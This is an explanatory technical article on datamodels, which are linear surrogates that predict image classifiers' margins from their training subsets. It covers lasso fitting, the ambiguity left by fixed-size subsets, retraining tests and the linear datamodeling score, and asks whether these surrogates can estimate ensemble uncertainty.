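# Datamodels as Linear Surrogates for Model Training, and Their Use to Estimate Uncertainty and Other Measures

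## What datamodels predict and what ensemble uncertainty measures

A datamodel is a simple formula that predicts what a machine-learning model would output on one chosen input after training on a given part of its training set. *Datamodels* (Ilyas, Park and colleagues, 2022) introduced the idea and applied it to image classifiers, neural networks that sort pictures into classes such as "dog" or "truck". This work belongs to training-data attribution, which estimates how each training example contributes to a trained model's behaviour. A mostly separate line of research estimates how far to trust a single prediction, often by training several models and comparing their predictions. In *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, Jain and Bates (2025, revised 2026) proposed joining the two. They reasoned that a function from training data to predictions can replace repeated training, so it should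 also yield an estimate of uncertainty.

### Training as a function of the data

A learning algorithm turns a training set S of n examples, each an input with its correct label, into a model. For a neural network, the algorithm starts from random parameters and adjusts them in many small steps until the network's errors on the examples are low. For a fixed input x, called the target example, Ilyas and colleagues treat training on a subset S′ of S and running the resulting model on x as a single function of S′, written f(x; S′). Its value is one number that describes the model's output.

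Computing a single value of this function requires a full training run, and there are 2ⁿ subsets. For CIFAR-10, a standard dataset with 50,000 small training images, the number of subsets has more than 15,000 digits.

The output on x is also random, even for fixed data, because training twice on the same S′ generally produces two different networks, which can give different outputs. This variation between models with the same training data is called training randomness. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) lists three usual sources: the random starting parameters, the order in which the algorithm goes through the examples, and data augmentation, which randomly alters the training inputs. Fixing the random seeds for all three may still leave some variation. *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021) points out that the underlying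 software libraries typically trade exact repeatability for speed, and that enforcing repeatability in the library it tested slows that library's operations by around 15%.

*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid et al., 2025) describes each training run as drawing one model from a probability distribution that the dataset determines. On this view, f(x; S′) is a random variable with a mean and a spread, and changing S′ can change either.

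Suppose someone wants to know how a prediction would change if 200 particular training images were removed. The direct method is to retrain the model without them several times, to average out the randomness in training, and then repeat this for the next set of 200. A surrogate is a simple function that approximates the result without retraining for each new set, and it is quick to evaluate and easy to inspect.

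### The datamodel

Ilyas and colleagues define a datamodel as a surrogate for f(x; ·) that takes as input only which training examples are in the subset. What the images look like plays no part. One can therefore write any subset as a list of n numbers, with wᵢ = 1 if training example i is present and wᵢ = 0 if it is absent. The definition allows any parametric function of this list, but the usual choice is a weighted sum:

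g(w) = θ₀ + θ₁w₁ + θ₂w₂ + … + θₙwₙ

Here θ₀ is a constant and θᵢ is the predicted effect of including example i. The θ values come from a regression on the outputs of many models, each trained on a different random subset.

Suppose a datamodel covers three training examples, with θ₀ = 0.5 and weights of 1.2, 0.4 and −0.3. It predicts 1.8 when all three examples are present and 0.6 without the first. Removing the first example lowers the prediction by 1.2 whatever else is in the training set. Real training can behave differently. If two images are near-duplicates and the network can learn the same thing from either one, removing one has almost no effect, but removing both has a large effect. This is an interaction, meaning that the effect of one training example depends on which others are present, and no choice of weights can reproduce it exactly.

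The number that f records is a matter of choice too. A classifier computes one raw score for each class, the logit, and picks the class with the highest. Ilyas and colleagues considered recording only whether the model gets x right, 1 or 0, but this throws away how confident the model was, and least-squares regression is a poor fit for outcomes with just two values. They settled on the correct-class margin:

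margin = (logit of the true class) − (highest logit among the wrong classes)

A positive margin means a correct classification, and a larger one means that the true class won by more.

Each target example needs its own datamodel. The 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 therefore need 10,000 datamodels, each with 50,000 weights, but the same pool of retrained models can be used to fit all of them.

A datamodel also describes a learning algorithm rather than any particular trained network. The regression uses a very large number of networks, each trained on its own subset from its own random start, and the resulting formula predicts how a newly trained network would tend to behave. *MAGIC* (2025) contrasts this with predicting how one specific model would have behaved had its data been different, with all randomness held fixed. That task is harder because correct predictions for every specific model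 could be averaged over random seeds to give the algorithm's average behaviour, but a method that predicted the average correctly could still be wrong about each specific model. This matters for uncertainty because an ensemble measures the differences between specific models.

### From scores to probabilities and entropy

Uncertainty measures usually start from probabilities, so the logits need converting. The standard conversion is the softmax function, given for example by Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. With logits z₁, …, z_K for K classes, the probability of class k is

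p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

The results are positive and add up to one, but treating them as probabilities also requires them to be calibrated. For example, among 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8, about 80 should be correct.

With two classes, the margin determines the softmax probability of the true class, which is the sigmoid 1/(1 + exp(−margin)). A margin of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and a margin of 2.2 gives 0.9. With more classes, the probability also depends on the scores of the lower-ranked wrong classes. For example, with ten classes and a margin of 2, the true class gets a probability of about 0.88 if one wrong class is the runner-up and the other eight have very low scores, but about 0.45 if all nine wrong classes tie.

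Shannon entropy condenses a set of class probabilities into one measure of how spread out they are:

H(p) = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + … + p_K log₂ p_K)

Entropy, measured in bits, is 0 when one class has all the probability, 1 when the probability is split evenly between two classes, and about 3.3 when it is split evenly among ten.

### Two reasons for an uncertain prediction

Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the outcome itself, while epistemic uncertainty is the part that more data or knowledge could remove. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates the difference by comparing a coin flip with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili might give even odds in both cases, but a dictionary would settle the question about the word, and no amount of study would settle the coin flip.

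The boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on how one sets up the problem. If two classes overlap given the measured features, the uncertainty counts as aleatoric, or "irreducible", because more examples of the same kind will not separate the classes. But measuring additional features can reduce it, as *JUCAL* (2026) notes.

A single softmax output cannot distinguish the two kinds of uncertainty. A network that outputs 0.5 may have correctly learned that the classes are evenly mixed at this input, or it may have seen too few similar examples to learn anything there. Training several networks helps to tell these cases apart. Agreement on 0.5 suggests that the classes are mixed, while scattered probabilities suggest a lack of knowledge.

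One of two common ways to get several networks from one dataset is a deep ensemble, the method described in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016). Its members have the same architecture and train on the same full training set but use different random seeds, so they differ only because of randomness in training. The ensemble's prediction is the average of its members' probabilities, and the recommended default is five members.

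The bootstrap changes the data instead. Efron's original version (1979) draws n examples with replacement from a training set of n, refits the model, and repeats. In each refit, some examples appear more than once and others not at all. A particular example appears at least once with probability 1 − (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, or about 63% for large n. The variation among the refits estimates how much the result would have varied with a different sample of the same size. Rubin's Bayesian version (1981) gives the examples Dirichlet weights, which are random positive weights that sum to one, so no example drops out entirely. Jain and Bates use this version for neural networks, hypothesizing that a network will fit the training data better if it still sees all of it. Each refit of a network normally uses a new random seed as well, so an ordinary bootstrap mixes the effect of the data with training randomness.

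### Mutual information, worked by hand

Mutual information (MI) turns the scatter among models into a number. For M models with class probabilities p⁽¹⁾, …, p⁽ᴹ⁾ on the same input,

MI = H(average of the p⁽ᵐ⁾) − average of the H(p⁽ᵐ⁾)

In the usual interpretation, the entropy of the ensemble's averaged prediction is the total uncertainty, the average entropy of the individual models' predictions is the aleatoric part, and the difference between the two is the epistemic part.

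Suppose there are two classes, A and B, and two models that give A probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5. The averaged prediction is 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B, with an entropy of −0.7 log₂ 0.7 − 0.3 log₂ 0.3 ≈ 0.881 bits. The first model's prediction has an entropy of about 0.469 bits and the second's has an entropy of 1 bit, so their average entropy is about 0.734 bits. The mutual information is the difference, 0.881 − 0.734 ≈ 0.147 bits.

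Other pairs of models with the same averaged prediction give very different values:

| Probabilities for class A | Entropy of the average (bits) | Average entropy (bits) | MI (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.7 | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0 |
| 0.9 and 0.5 | 0.881 | 0.734 | 0.147 |
| 1.0 and 0.4 | 0.881 | 0.485 | 0.396 |

So knowing the average prediction, even exactly, does not tell anyone the MI.

The formula comes from Bayesian statistics, where the average is over a posterior, a probability distribution over model parameters given the data. In that setting, MI is the expected drop in uncertainty about the label from learning the correct parameters. Computing the posterior for a neural network is generally infeasible, so practitioners average over a few trained networks instead.

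MI is a contested measure of epistemic uncertainty. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Wimmer, Sale and colleagues, 2022) argues that MI is not highest when ignorance is greatest. If the probability of class A could be anything from 0 to 1 with equal chance, a common way to represent knowing nothing, MI is about 0.28 bits. If the probability is known to be either 0 or 1, with equal chance, MI reaches its two-class maximum of 1 bit. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that MI only estimates how much the prediction's entropy would fall with unlimited further data, and that the estimate's error can be large. A surrogate that reproduced an ensemble's MI perfectly would have the same problems.

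### From the margin to other quantities

Researchers fit a datamodel to predict one number, the margin. When may they use it to estimate another, such as the disagreement among models?

Predicting the effect of removing a group of training examples is close to a datamodel's original purpose, since the predicted effect is the sum of their weights and the result is still a margin. Estimating disagreement is further from that purpose, as the two models from the worked example show. With two classes, their probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5 correspond to margins of 2.20 and 0. Suppose both models had the same training data and differed only in their seeds. They would then have the same wᵢ, so a least-squares fit could do no better than predict the mean margin, 1.10. The sigmoid converts this to a probability of 0.75, whereas the ensemble's average is 0.7. A single predicted value has an MI of zero,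 so the disagreement is lost even though the datamodel predicts the mean margin without error.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues draw the same distinction for single training examples. They define an example's mean influence as how much its presence shifts the average output, and its variance-increase influence as how much removing it increases the output's variance. A datamodel's weights estimate effects on the average output, so a training example that reduced the variance across runs without changing the mean could have a weight of zero.

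Jain and Bates propose varying the datamodel's input to get a spread of predictions. Their method draws many sets of Dirichlet weights, computes a predicted margin for each, converts the margins to probabilities, and applies the MI formula as though each probability came from a separately trained network. This imitates a bootstrap without any new training, but it relies on three assumptions that were not checked when the datamodel was fitted. First, the datamodel must hold for fractional weights on all examples, although it was fitted to subsets. Second, the margin must carry enough information about the class probabilities, which it may not in a ten-class problem. Third, the disagreement caused by changes in the data must make up most of the total disagreement, or at least rise and fall with it from one target example to the next, because the predicted spread does not include variation from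 seeds.

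## Fitting a linear datamodel from retrained models

Fitting a datamodel is an ordinary regression on a dataset in which each row pairs one training subset with the margin of a network trained on it. *DsDm* (2024), a paper on choosing training data, calls the method data regression and identifies collecting the rows as the computationally expensive step, since each row requires a training run.

### The procedure

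For a target example x, Ilyas and colleagues go through five steps:

1. Choose a fraction α and draw m random subsets of the training set, each with exactly αn examples. Every subset of that size is equally likely.
2. Train a new network from scratch on each subset.
3. Run each network on x and record the margin.
4. Split the pairs of subset and margin into a fitting set, a validation set and a test set.
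5. Find the weights that best predict the margins in the fitting set, use the validation set to tune the regression, and measure accuracy on the test set.

Let wⱼᵢ be the value of wᵢ for subset j, and let yⱼ be the margin of network j. The regression chooses θ₀, θ₁, …, θₙ to minimise

(1/m) Σⱼ (θ₀ + Σᵢ θᵢwⱼᵢ − yⱼ)² + λ Σᵢ |θᵢ|

The first term is the average squared error. The second is an L1 penalty, which grows with the absolute values of the weights but excludes the constant θ₀. λ sets the penalty's strength, and λ = 0 gives ordinary least squares. Least squares with an L1 penalty is called the lasso.

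For subsets containing half of CIFAR-10, Ilyas and colleagues trained m = 300,000 networks. They set 50,000 aside for validation and solved the regression on the other 250,000 at 100 values of λ. For each target example, they chose the λ with the lowest validation error and refit the regression with it on all 300,000 networks. The public release of these runs, *datamodels data* (Ilyas, Park and colleagues, 2022), lists another 10,000 networks per setting that were used only for evaluation.

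The choice of α affects which training examples get weight. For a typical picture of a plane against a blue sky, almost every subset contains plenty of similar planes when α is near 1, so the margin hardly varies and no single image gets much weight, even if the planes matter a great deal as a group. With a small α, some subsets contain very few similar planes, and the regression can divide the group's effect among its members. A large α is needed for an unusual picture that networks classify correctly only because of a few training images. In small subsets, those few images are usually missing along with most of the training set, which makes their effect hard to isolate.

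Ilyas and colleagues checked this reasoning in a simulation where the trained model was a linear regression on 125 data points with 150 yes-or-no features. They fitted datamodels from a million subsets and tested how well they predicted the effect of removing every point with a given feature. Larger α worked better for rare features and smaller α for common ones. They had no theory for choosing α, so they fitted datamodels at several values.

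### Margins instead of right and wrong

For more than 30% of the CIFAR-10 test images, the trained networks were either all correct or all incorrect. Correctness is constant for these images, so a regression on it could not reveal any effect of the training data, whereas the margin still varies across networks.

Other continuous outputs would also vary, such as the probability of the true class or the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of that probability. Ilyas and colleagues chose among the outputs by checking which had roughly normal noise, because least squares suits such noise. They trained 200 networks on a single subset and tested, for each image, whether the 200 outputs looked like draws from a normal distribution. For correctness, probability and loss, the test rejected normality for almost every image. For the margin, the p-values were spread evenly between 0 and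 1, as they would be for normal data. Ilyas and colleagues treat this test as a heuristic, since normal noise is neither necessary nor sufficient for least squares to work.

They also measured how much the choice of output matters, using a simpler estimator called the difference of means. For each training example, it subtracts the average output of the networks trained without the example from the average output of those trained with it. They scored it by how often its predictions ranked a network that classified the target correctly above one that did not, where guessing gives 0.5. With correctness as the output, going from 25,000 to 100,000 networks raised the score from 0.529 to 0.555. Switching to the margin, with the same 100,000 networks, raised it to 0.653, a larger gain than training four times as many networks had given. Replacing the difference of means with the lasso then raised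 it to 0.724.

### One pool of networks for every target

The same pool of networks can serve every target because training doesn't involve the target example, unless the target is itself in the training set. The table of zeros and ones stays the same for every target, and only the column of margins changes. A new target requires one evaluation per network and one more regression, but no training. Once the outputs are recorded, the networks are no longer needed. For half-size CIFAR-10 subsets, the released subsets and margins take up 49 GB. The release also includes another 346 GB of logits for all ten classes, so anyone can fit a datamodel to a different function of the logits without training more networks.

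Sharing the pool correlates the errors in datamodels for similar targets, as Ilyas and colleagues point out. For example, if one network happens to give an unusually large margin on a picture of a dog, it will probably do the same on other pictures of dogs. Averaging over many similar targets therefore removes less error than it would with separate pools.

When a target x is also a training example, a network trained on x has fitted it directly, so its margin on x reflects that fit as well as what it learned from the other examples. Ilyas and colleagues therefore exclude every network whose subset contained x, which leaves about 150,000 of the 300,000 networks at α = 0.5. The entry for x is zero in all the remaining rows, so they contain no information about the weight of x on its own prediction, and the penalty sets that weight to zero.

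### Why the regression needs a penalty

Ilyas and colleagues justify the L1 penalty by arguing that a prediction probably does not depend on every training example. The prediction for a picture of a frog may depend on some other frog pictures and a few confusing pictures from other classes, but not on most pictures of trucks. An L1 penalty suits this expectation because it makes many weights exactly zero instead of just small.

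In random half-size subsets (α = 0.5), the presence of one example is almost uncorrelated with the presence of another. Under the formula above, each least-squares weight therefore moves towards zero by roughly 2λ, and any weight already within that distance becomes zero. The largest λ in the search for CIFAR-10 test images was 0.01, which removes weights smaller than about 0.02 in magnitude, measured in margin units.

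Without the penalty (λ = 0), datamodels fitted to 300,000 networks made worse predictions on new subsets than datamodels fitted to 10,000 networks with a tuned λ. The unpenalised datamodels did well on the subsets used to fit them, so they were overfitting.

Even 300,000 rows are too few for 50,000 weights, because each row records a single training run and is very noisy. Suppose that the best possible datamodel would still predict each margin with error variance σ², much of it from training randomness. By a standard approximation for least squares, estimating n weights from m rows adds about σ²n/(m − n) to the squared error on new subsets, which here is σ² × 50,000/250,000, or 0.2σ². If only 500 weights mattered and we knew which ones, 10,000 rows would add only about 0.05σ². The lasso has to find the relevant weights itself and also shrinks them, so it will not do as well, but the comparison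 shows why exploiting sparsity can reduce error more than a thirtyfold increase in training runs.

The penalty also biases the weights toward zero. If thousands of training examples each had a tiny real effect, the lasso would set most of their weights to zero, although together those effects might matter. Cross-validation limits the resulting error only for subsets like those used in validation. The fit also gives a single estimate for each weight, without a confidence interval. Ilyas and colleagues list such intervals as future work.

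### Scale and cost

Ilyas and colleagues applied the procedure to two datasets. They trained a ResNet-9, a small version of a widely used image classifier design, on CIFAR-10. They trained the larger ResNet-18 on Functional Map of the World (FMoW), a dataset of satellite images in 62 land-use classes. They used the FMoW images from 2012, with 21,404 for training and 3,138 for testing.

| α | CIFAR-10 networks | CIFAR-10 accuracy | FMoW networks | FMoW accuracy |
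|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,500,000 | 71.6% | none | none |
| 0.2 | 750,000 | 81.6% | 375,000 | 14.7% |
| 0.5 | 300,000 | 89.6% | 150,000 | 26.0% |
| 0.75 | 600,000 | 91.8% | 300,000 | 31.2% |

Networks trained on all the data reach 93.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 33.8% on FMoW. The FMoW accuracy is low partly because Ilyas and colleagues started from random parameters instead of a network pretrained on other images, to isolate the role of the FMoW data. At α = 0.5, the FMoW networks misclassify about three-quarters of the test images, so most of the margins are negative.

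Each weight depends on comparing networks trained with an example to networks trained without it, so the smaller of these two groups limits the precision. The total number of networks varies with α, but the smaller group always contains about 150,000 networks for CIFAR-10 and about 75,000 for FMoW. The smaller group is the networks trained with the example at α = 0.1 and 0.2, and the networks trained without it at α = 0.75.

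Training one CIFAR-10 network at α = 0.5 takes 17 seconds on a single A100 GPU, so the whole pool takes 300,000 × 17 = 5.1 million seconds, or about 59 GPU-days. A machine with eight such GPUs would finish in just over a week. All 60,000 CIFAR-10 training and test images share this pool, which averages 85 GPU-seconds of network training per datamodel. Training a separate pool for each image would take 59 GPU-days per datamodel.

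If training time is proportional to subset size, the pools at α = 0.1 and 0.2 also take about 59 GPU-days each and the pool at α = 0.75 takes about 177, bringing the total to roughly 350 GPU-days. The 17-second training time does not apply to FMoW, because its images have 49 times as many pixels and its network is larger.

Fitting the regressions could easily have taken more compute than training the models. At α = 0.5, the table of inputs has 300,000 rows and 50,000 columns, about 60 GB of data, and standard lasso software ran out of memory or did not finish in a reasonable time. An existing GPU solver worked but needed several GPU-hours per datamodel. At three hours each, 60,000 datamodels would take 7,500 GPU-days, more than a hundred times the compute needed to train the half-size pool. Ilyas and colleagues rewrote the solver to read the data faster and to fit the datamodels for the whole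 test set in one pass.

Much of this computation is due to the number of unknowns, which can be smaller than the number of individual examples. *Convex Dataset Valuation for Post-Training* (2026) also uses fixed-size random subsets and a lasso, but it values whole datasets for post-training (the training that follows a model's initial training), so its regression has one weight per dataset. Gradient-based methods avoid most of the retraining but are somewhat less accurate.

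### What subsets of one size leave undetermined

Because every subset in the procedure has the same size, there are some things the regression cannot learn. This follows from the formula, not from an experiment, and a case with four training examples is enough to show it.

Let θ₀ = 0.5 and let the weights be 1.0, 0.5, −0.5 and 0.2. With α = 0.5 there are six possible subsets, and their outputs, without any noise, are:

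| Examples in the subset | 1, 2 | 1, 3 | 1, 4 | 2, 3 | 2, 4 | 3, 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.2 |

If we add 0.1 to every weight and subtract 0.2 from the constant, θ₀ becomes 0.3 and the weights become 1.1, 0.6, −0.4 and 0.3. The subset with examples 1 and 2 still gives 0.3 + 1.1 + 0.6 = 2.0, and the subset with 3 and 4 still gives 0.3 − 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.2. All six outputs stay the same because each subset contains exactly two examples, so the 0.2 added through the weights cancels the 0.2 subtracted from the constant. But with all four examples present, the original datamodel predicts 1.7 and the altered one predicts 1.9.

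Adding any number c to every weight and subtracting αnc from the constant does not change the prediction for any subset of size αn, but it changes the prediction for the full training set by (1 − α)nc. For CIFAR-10 at α = 0.5, setting c = 0.0001 raises the full-data prediction by 2.5. With two classes, that would raise a probability from 50% to about 92%.

If all the subsets have the same size, even unlimited pairs of subsets and outputs determine a linear datamodel's weights only up to a common shift, meaning the same constant added to every weight. *DsDm* describes data regression as recovering the true weights once there are enough pairs, but this does not hold for subsets of a fixed size, which it mentions as a standard choice. Validation cannot identify the true weights either, because the validation subsets have the same size and all the shifted versions predict their outputs equally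 well.

Filmus and Mossel (2015), in *Harmonicity and Invariance on Slices of the Boolean Cube*, describe the same ambiguity for functions on fixed-size subsets. Such a function can be written as a polynomial in more than one way, because the zeros and ones that mark which elements are included always have the same sum. An extra condition makes the polynomial unique. For a weighted sum, the weights must add up to zero. In the toy case, this condition gives weights of 0.7, 0.2, −0.8 and −0.1 and a constant of 1.1. The full-data prediction is then also 1.1, the average of the six outputs, as if doubling the data made no difference on average.

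The difference of means also gives weights that sum to zero. In the toy case they are 0.93, 0.27, −1.07 and −0.13, which are the earlier zero-sum weights multiplied by 4/3. Ilyas and colleagues argue that at α = 0.5 the difference of means and least squares agree up to scale when there are many networks. Their proof inverts a matrix, but that matrix has no inverse because all the subsets have the same size. Choosing the least-squares solution with the smallest sum of squared weights repairs the proof, with a slightly different scale factor. The weights in that solution also sum to zero.

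All the shifted versions have the same squared error, so the lasso penalty selects the one with the smallest sum of absolute weights. This sum is smallest when zero is a median of the weights, meaning that at most half of them are positive and at most half are negative. In the toy case, the sum is 2.2 for the original weights and 2.4 for the weights raised by 0.1. Subtracting any constant between 0.2 and 0.5 from each original weight lowers the sum to its minimum of 1.8, so these versions are tied. Their full-data predictions range from 1.3 down to 0.7, compared with 1.7 for the original weights. There is no tie if more than half of the weights are exactly zero, as one would hope in a sparse datamodel with 50,000 weights.

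Using the lasso therefore means assuming that the typical training example has no effect on the target. This is plausible for most pairs of images, but it is also plausible that every additional image helps slightly, and a benefit of 0.0001 per image would be far too small to notice in any single weight. CIFAR-10 accuracy rises from 89.6% with half the data to 93.0% with all of it, so outputs depend on the size of the training set, but we can't estimate how from subsets that all contain 25,000 images.

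Including subsets of different sizes in one regression would determine the common shift in the weights, provided that the same weights hold at every size. Comparing the datamodel's full-data prediction with networks trained on all the data would also determine it. Ilyas and colleagues trained 10,000 such networks for CIFAR-10 as a baseline for experiments on removing images, but did not use them in the regression. *Convex Dataset Valuation for Post-Training* includes a variant that replaces the zeros and ones with a random pattern of −1, 0 and +1, and measures the difference between two training runs for each pattern. This difference depends on a common shift in the weights when the two runs use different numbers of datasets.

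How much the gap matters depends on how the datamodel is used. It doesn't affect comparisons between two subsets of equal size, because the shift cancels. Predicting the effect of removing k examples from the full set involves an error of kc, which is only 0.02 for 200 images and c = 0.0001. But the predicted margin for the full training set would be off by 2.5, and a probability or entropy computed from it would also be wrong.

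## Retraining tests on random subsets and chosen removals

The most direct way to check a datamodel is to train networks on a new training set and compare their margins with the margin it predicts. Ilyas and colleagues did this with new random subsets like those used to fit the datamodel, and with training sets from which they had removed the images most likely to matter.

### Fresh random subsets

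Ilyas and colleagues drew new random halves of CIFAR-10, trained 100 networks on each, and averaged each test image's margin over those 100 networks. Across all pairs of test image and subset, the Pearson correlation between these averages and the datamodels' predictions was above 0.99.

This correlation pools all the test images, which makes a high value easier to achieve than it sounds. Easy images have large margins whatever the subset, while hard ones have small or negative margins. Suppose the average margin has a standard deviation of 4 across images, and each image's margin has a standard deviation of only 0.5 across subsets. A formula that ignored the subset and predicted each image's average margin would then have a pooled correlation of 0.992. Ilyas and colleagues also plotted three random images in separate colours, and the linear relationship held within each. But the pooled correlation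 doesn't measure how strong that relationship is for a typical image.

They also measured the squared error against single networks, which has a floor that no datamodel can get below. Write F(S) for the average margin over many training runs on subset S, f(S) for the margin of one network, and σ_ε² for the variance of f(S) around F(S), averaged over subsets. For a datamodel g and networks that played no part in fitting it,

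average of (g(S) − f(S))² = average of (g(S) − F(S))² + σ_ε²

The cross term vanishes because the deviation of f(S) from F(S) averages to zero for every subset. A perfect prediction of F(S) would still have error σ_ε², which comes entirely from training randomness. Ilyas and colleagues average σ_ε² over all test images to get their "optimal" error.

The remaining term, the error in predicting the average margin, has two sources. One is estimation error in the weights, which shrinks as the number of retrained networks m grows. The other is the gap between F(S) and the best possible weighted sum, which doesn't depend on m. The total error therefore falls towards the floor as m grows, but reaches it in the limit only if F(S) is a weighted sum. Ilyas and colleagues found that the error levels off only with far more networks than earlier estimates of single-example effects typically used, which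 was often fewer than the number of training examples.

### Removing chosen images

For the removal test, Ilyas and colleagues started from the full training set. Their targets were 300 CIFAR-10 test images, 30 from each class, and 100 FMoW test images. They used five rules to choose k images to remove for each target:

- the k images with the highest datamodel weights
- the k images with the lowest weights, meaning the most negative
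- the k images nearest to the target in a trained network's internal representation
- the k images with the highest influence-function scores, which use gradients to estimate how a model changes when one training example's weight changes slightly
- the k images with the highest scores from TracIn, a method that compares the gradients of the training image and the target at several points during training

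Six values of k between 10 and 1,280 gave 30 removals per target. The largest removal takes out 2.6% of CIFAR-10. According to the appendix, the three rules that don't use datamodel weights were applied to only 100 of the 300 targets on CIFAR-10, and the largest FMoW removals chosen by datamodel weight took out 640 images.

After most removals, they trained 20 networks and averaged their margins on the target. They calculated the drop by subtracting this average from the average margin of networks trained on all the data (10,000 networks for CIFAR-10 and 500 for FMoW). The datamodel predicts this drop by summing the removed images' weights. Across all targets, rules and sizes, the Pearson correlation between predicted and actual drops was 0.96 for CIFAR-10 and 0.90 for FMoW. The Spearman correlations, which compare only the rankings, were 0.98 and 0.94.

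This is a harder test than fresh random subsets because the training sets are very different from those used in the fit. They contain nearly 50,000 images instead of 25,000, and the missing images are chosen for their high weights instead of at random. A random half of CIFAR-10 contains about 640 of any 1,280 chosen images, with a standard deviation of about 18, so in practice every network in the fitting pool had trained on many of them. If images in the group can substitute for one another, removing them all could have a much larger effect than removing half would suggest. Selecting the highest weights also favours images whose weights were overestimated by chance, which inflates the predicted drop, although the lasso's shrinkage reduces it.

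The removal test also avoids the main problem with the pooled correlation above. It measures each drop from the target's own full-data margin, so hard and easy images have the same baseline. Pooling still raises the correlation somewhat, since removing 1,280 images usually has a larger effect than removing 10, and removing helpful images has the opposite effect to removing harmful ones. But the correlations were even higher within each selection rule than across all five. This suggests the scale or offset of the errors differs between rules, which would matter to anyone who needs the size of an effect and not just its rank.

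Ilyas and colleagues then looked for cases where the predictions would fail:

- Removing up to 10,240 images, about 20% of CIFAR-10, left more unexplained variation, but the correlation stayed high.
- Removing images that influence functions or TracIn rated as harmful to the prediction lowered the correlation, though it again stayed high. The effects were much smaller here than for removals chosen by datamodel weight.
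- Retraining a different architecture, ResNet-18, on the same reduced training sets also weakened the predictions somewhat.
- Removing up to 2,560 randomly chosen images with a weight of exactly zero had a negligible effect on the margin, as predicted.

The result for zero-weight images is relevant to the common shift in the weights, which subsets of one size leave undetermined. If each of these images added 0.0001 to the margin, removing 2,560 of them would lower it by about 0.26. Removing them had a negligible effect, which is some evidence for the lasso's assumption that a typical training image has no effect on the margin, at least near the full training set. It is weaker evidence about the whole range from 25,000 to 50,000 images, because each image could add a small benefit at first that fades as the training set grows.

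### Why the results depend on α

The correlations of 0.96 and 0.90 come from datamodels fitted at α = 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and α = 0.75 for FMoW. Datamodels fitted at other values of α also gave strong correlations, but the kinds of removal they predicted best varied with α.

Ilyas and colleagues interpret this by treating the expected output as a function of the probabilities with which each training example is independently included. The difference of means at a given α is approximately the slope of this function with respect to one example's probability when every example has probability α. A datamodel is then a local linear approximation around α, and predicting removals from the full training set means extrapolating it to where all the probabilities are around 1.

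A made-up case shows how far off the extrapolation can be. Suppose a group of near-duplicate images raises the target's margin by 1 if at least one of them is in the training set, and that extra copies add nothing. A copy makes a difference only when all the others are absent, so in a group of ten each copy's weight is about (1 − α)⁹. Removing the whole group from the full training set lowers the margin by exactly 1, but the predicted drop is the sum of the weights:

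| α | Predicted drop, group of 2 | Predicted drop, group of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 3.9 |
| 0.2 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.02 |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.00004 |

At α = 0.5 the prediction is right for a pair and almost zero for a group of ten. At α = 0.2 it is more accurate for the group of ten than for the pair. No single α gives accurate predictions for both, which fits the mixed results from retraining. The high correlations at α = 0.5 suggest that redundancy this extreme is not typical of CIFAR-10.

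### The linear datamodeling score

Many attribution methods produce a score for each training example without fitting a regression, so researchers needed a common test. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, introduced the linear datamodeling score (LDS). Given M random subsets S₁, …, S_M of equal size, and scores θᵢ for one target x,

LDS(x) = Spearman correlation between f(x; S₁), …, f(x; S_M) and g(S₁), …, g(S_M)

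where g(S) is the sum of θᵢ over the training examples in S. The LDS of a method is the average over many targets. Because each correlation involves only one target, differences between easy and hard images can't inflate it. Park and colleagues used 100 random halves of the training set, trained five networks on each, and used the average of the five outputs as f. The score has since become a standard benchmark, and Deng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *dattri*, include it in a software library for comparing attribution methods.

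The LDS measures how well scores rank random subsets. Fitting a datamodel optimises something very close to this, and Park and colleagues describe datamodels as an "oracle" of sorts for the LDS, though fitting them often takes a prohibitive amount of compute. Datamodels fitted to too few networks do not score especially well, however. On CIFAR-10, datamodels fitted to 5,000 networks, a tenth of the number of weights to estimate, had an LDS of 0.199, while TRAK, the gradient-based method that Park and colleagues propose, reached 0.271 with 20 networks. They note that datamodels can outperform TRAK with more compute.

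The LDS does not measure errors of scale or offset. Doubling every score, adding the same amount to every score, or adding 5 to every prediction leaves the ranking of the subsets unchanged. Suppose the retrained margins on three subsets are 1, 2 and 3, and a datamodel predicts 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Its LDS is a perfect 1. But with two classes, the retrained margins convert to probabilities between 0.73 and 0.95 for the true class, while the predicted margins convert to probabilities between 0.52 and 0.57, so any entropy computed from the predictions would be badly wrong.

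Squared error does penalise such mistakes. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (Heidari, Arefin and colleagues, 2026) uses a normalised version of it to compare linear datamodels with more flexible ones, including on some tasks that a weighted sum models poorly.

### How training randomness lowers the score

An LDS well below 1 does not necessarily mean that the scores are bad, because the retrained outputs are noisy too. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, work out how much this matters. Let σ_F² be the variance of the average output F(S) across random subsets, and let λ = σ_ε²/σ_F² be the noise-to-signal ratio. Averaging R networks per subset, each with its own seed, leaves noise with variance σ_ε²/R. The noise is unrelated to the predictions, so it does not change their covariance with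 the outputs, but it raises the variance of the outputs from σ_F² to σ_F² + σ_ε²/R. Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives

ρ_R = ρ/√(1 + λ/R)

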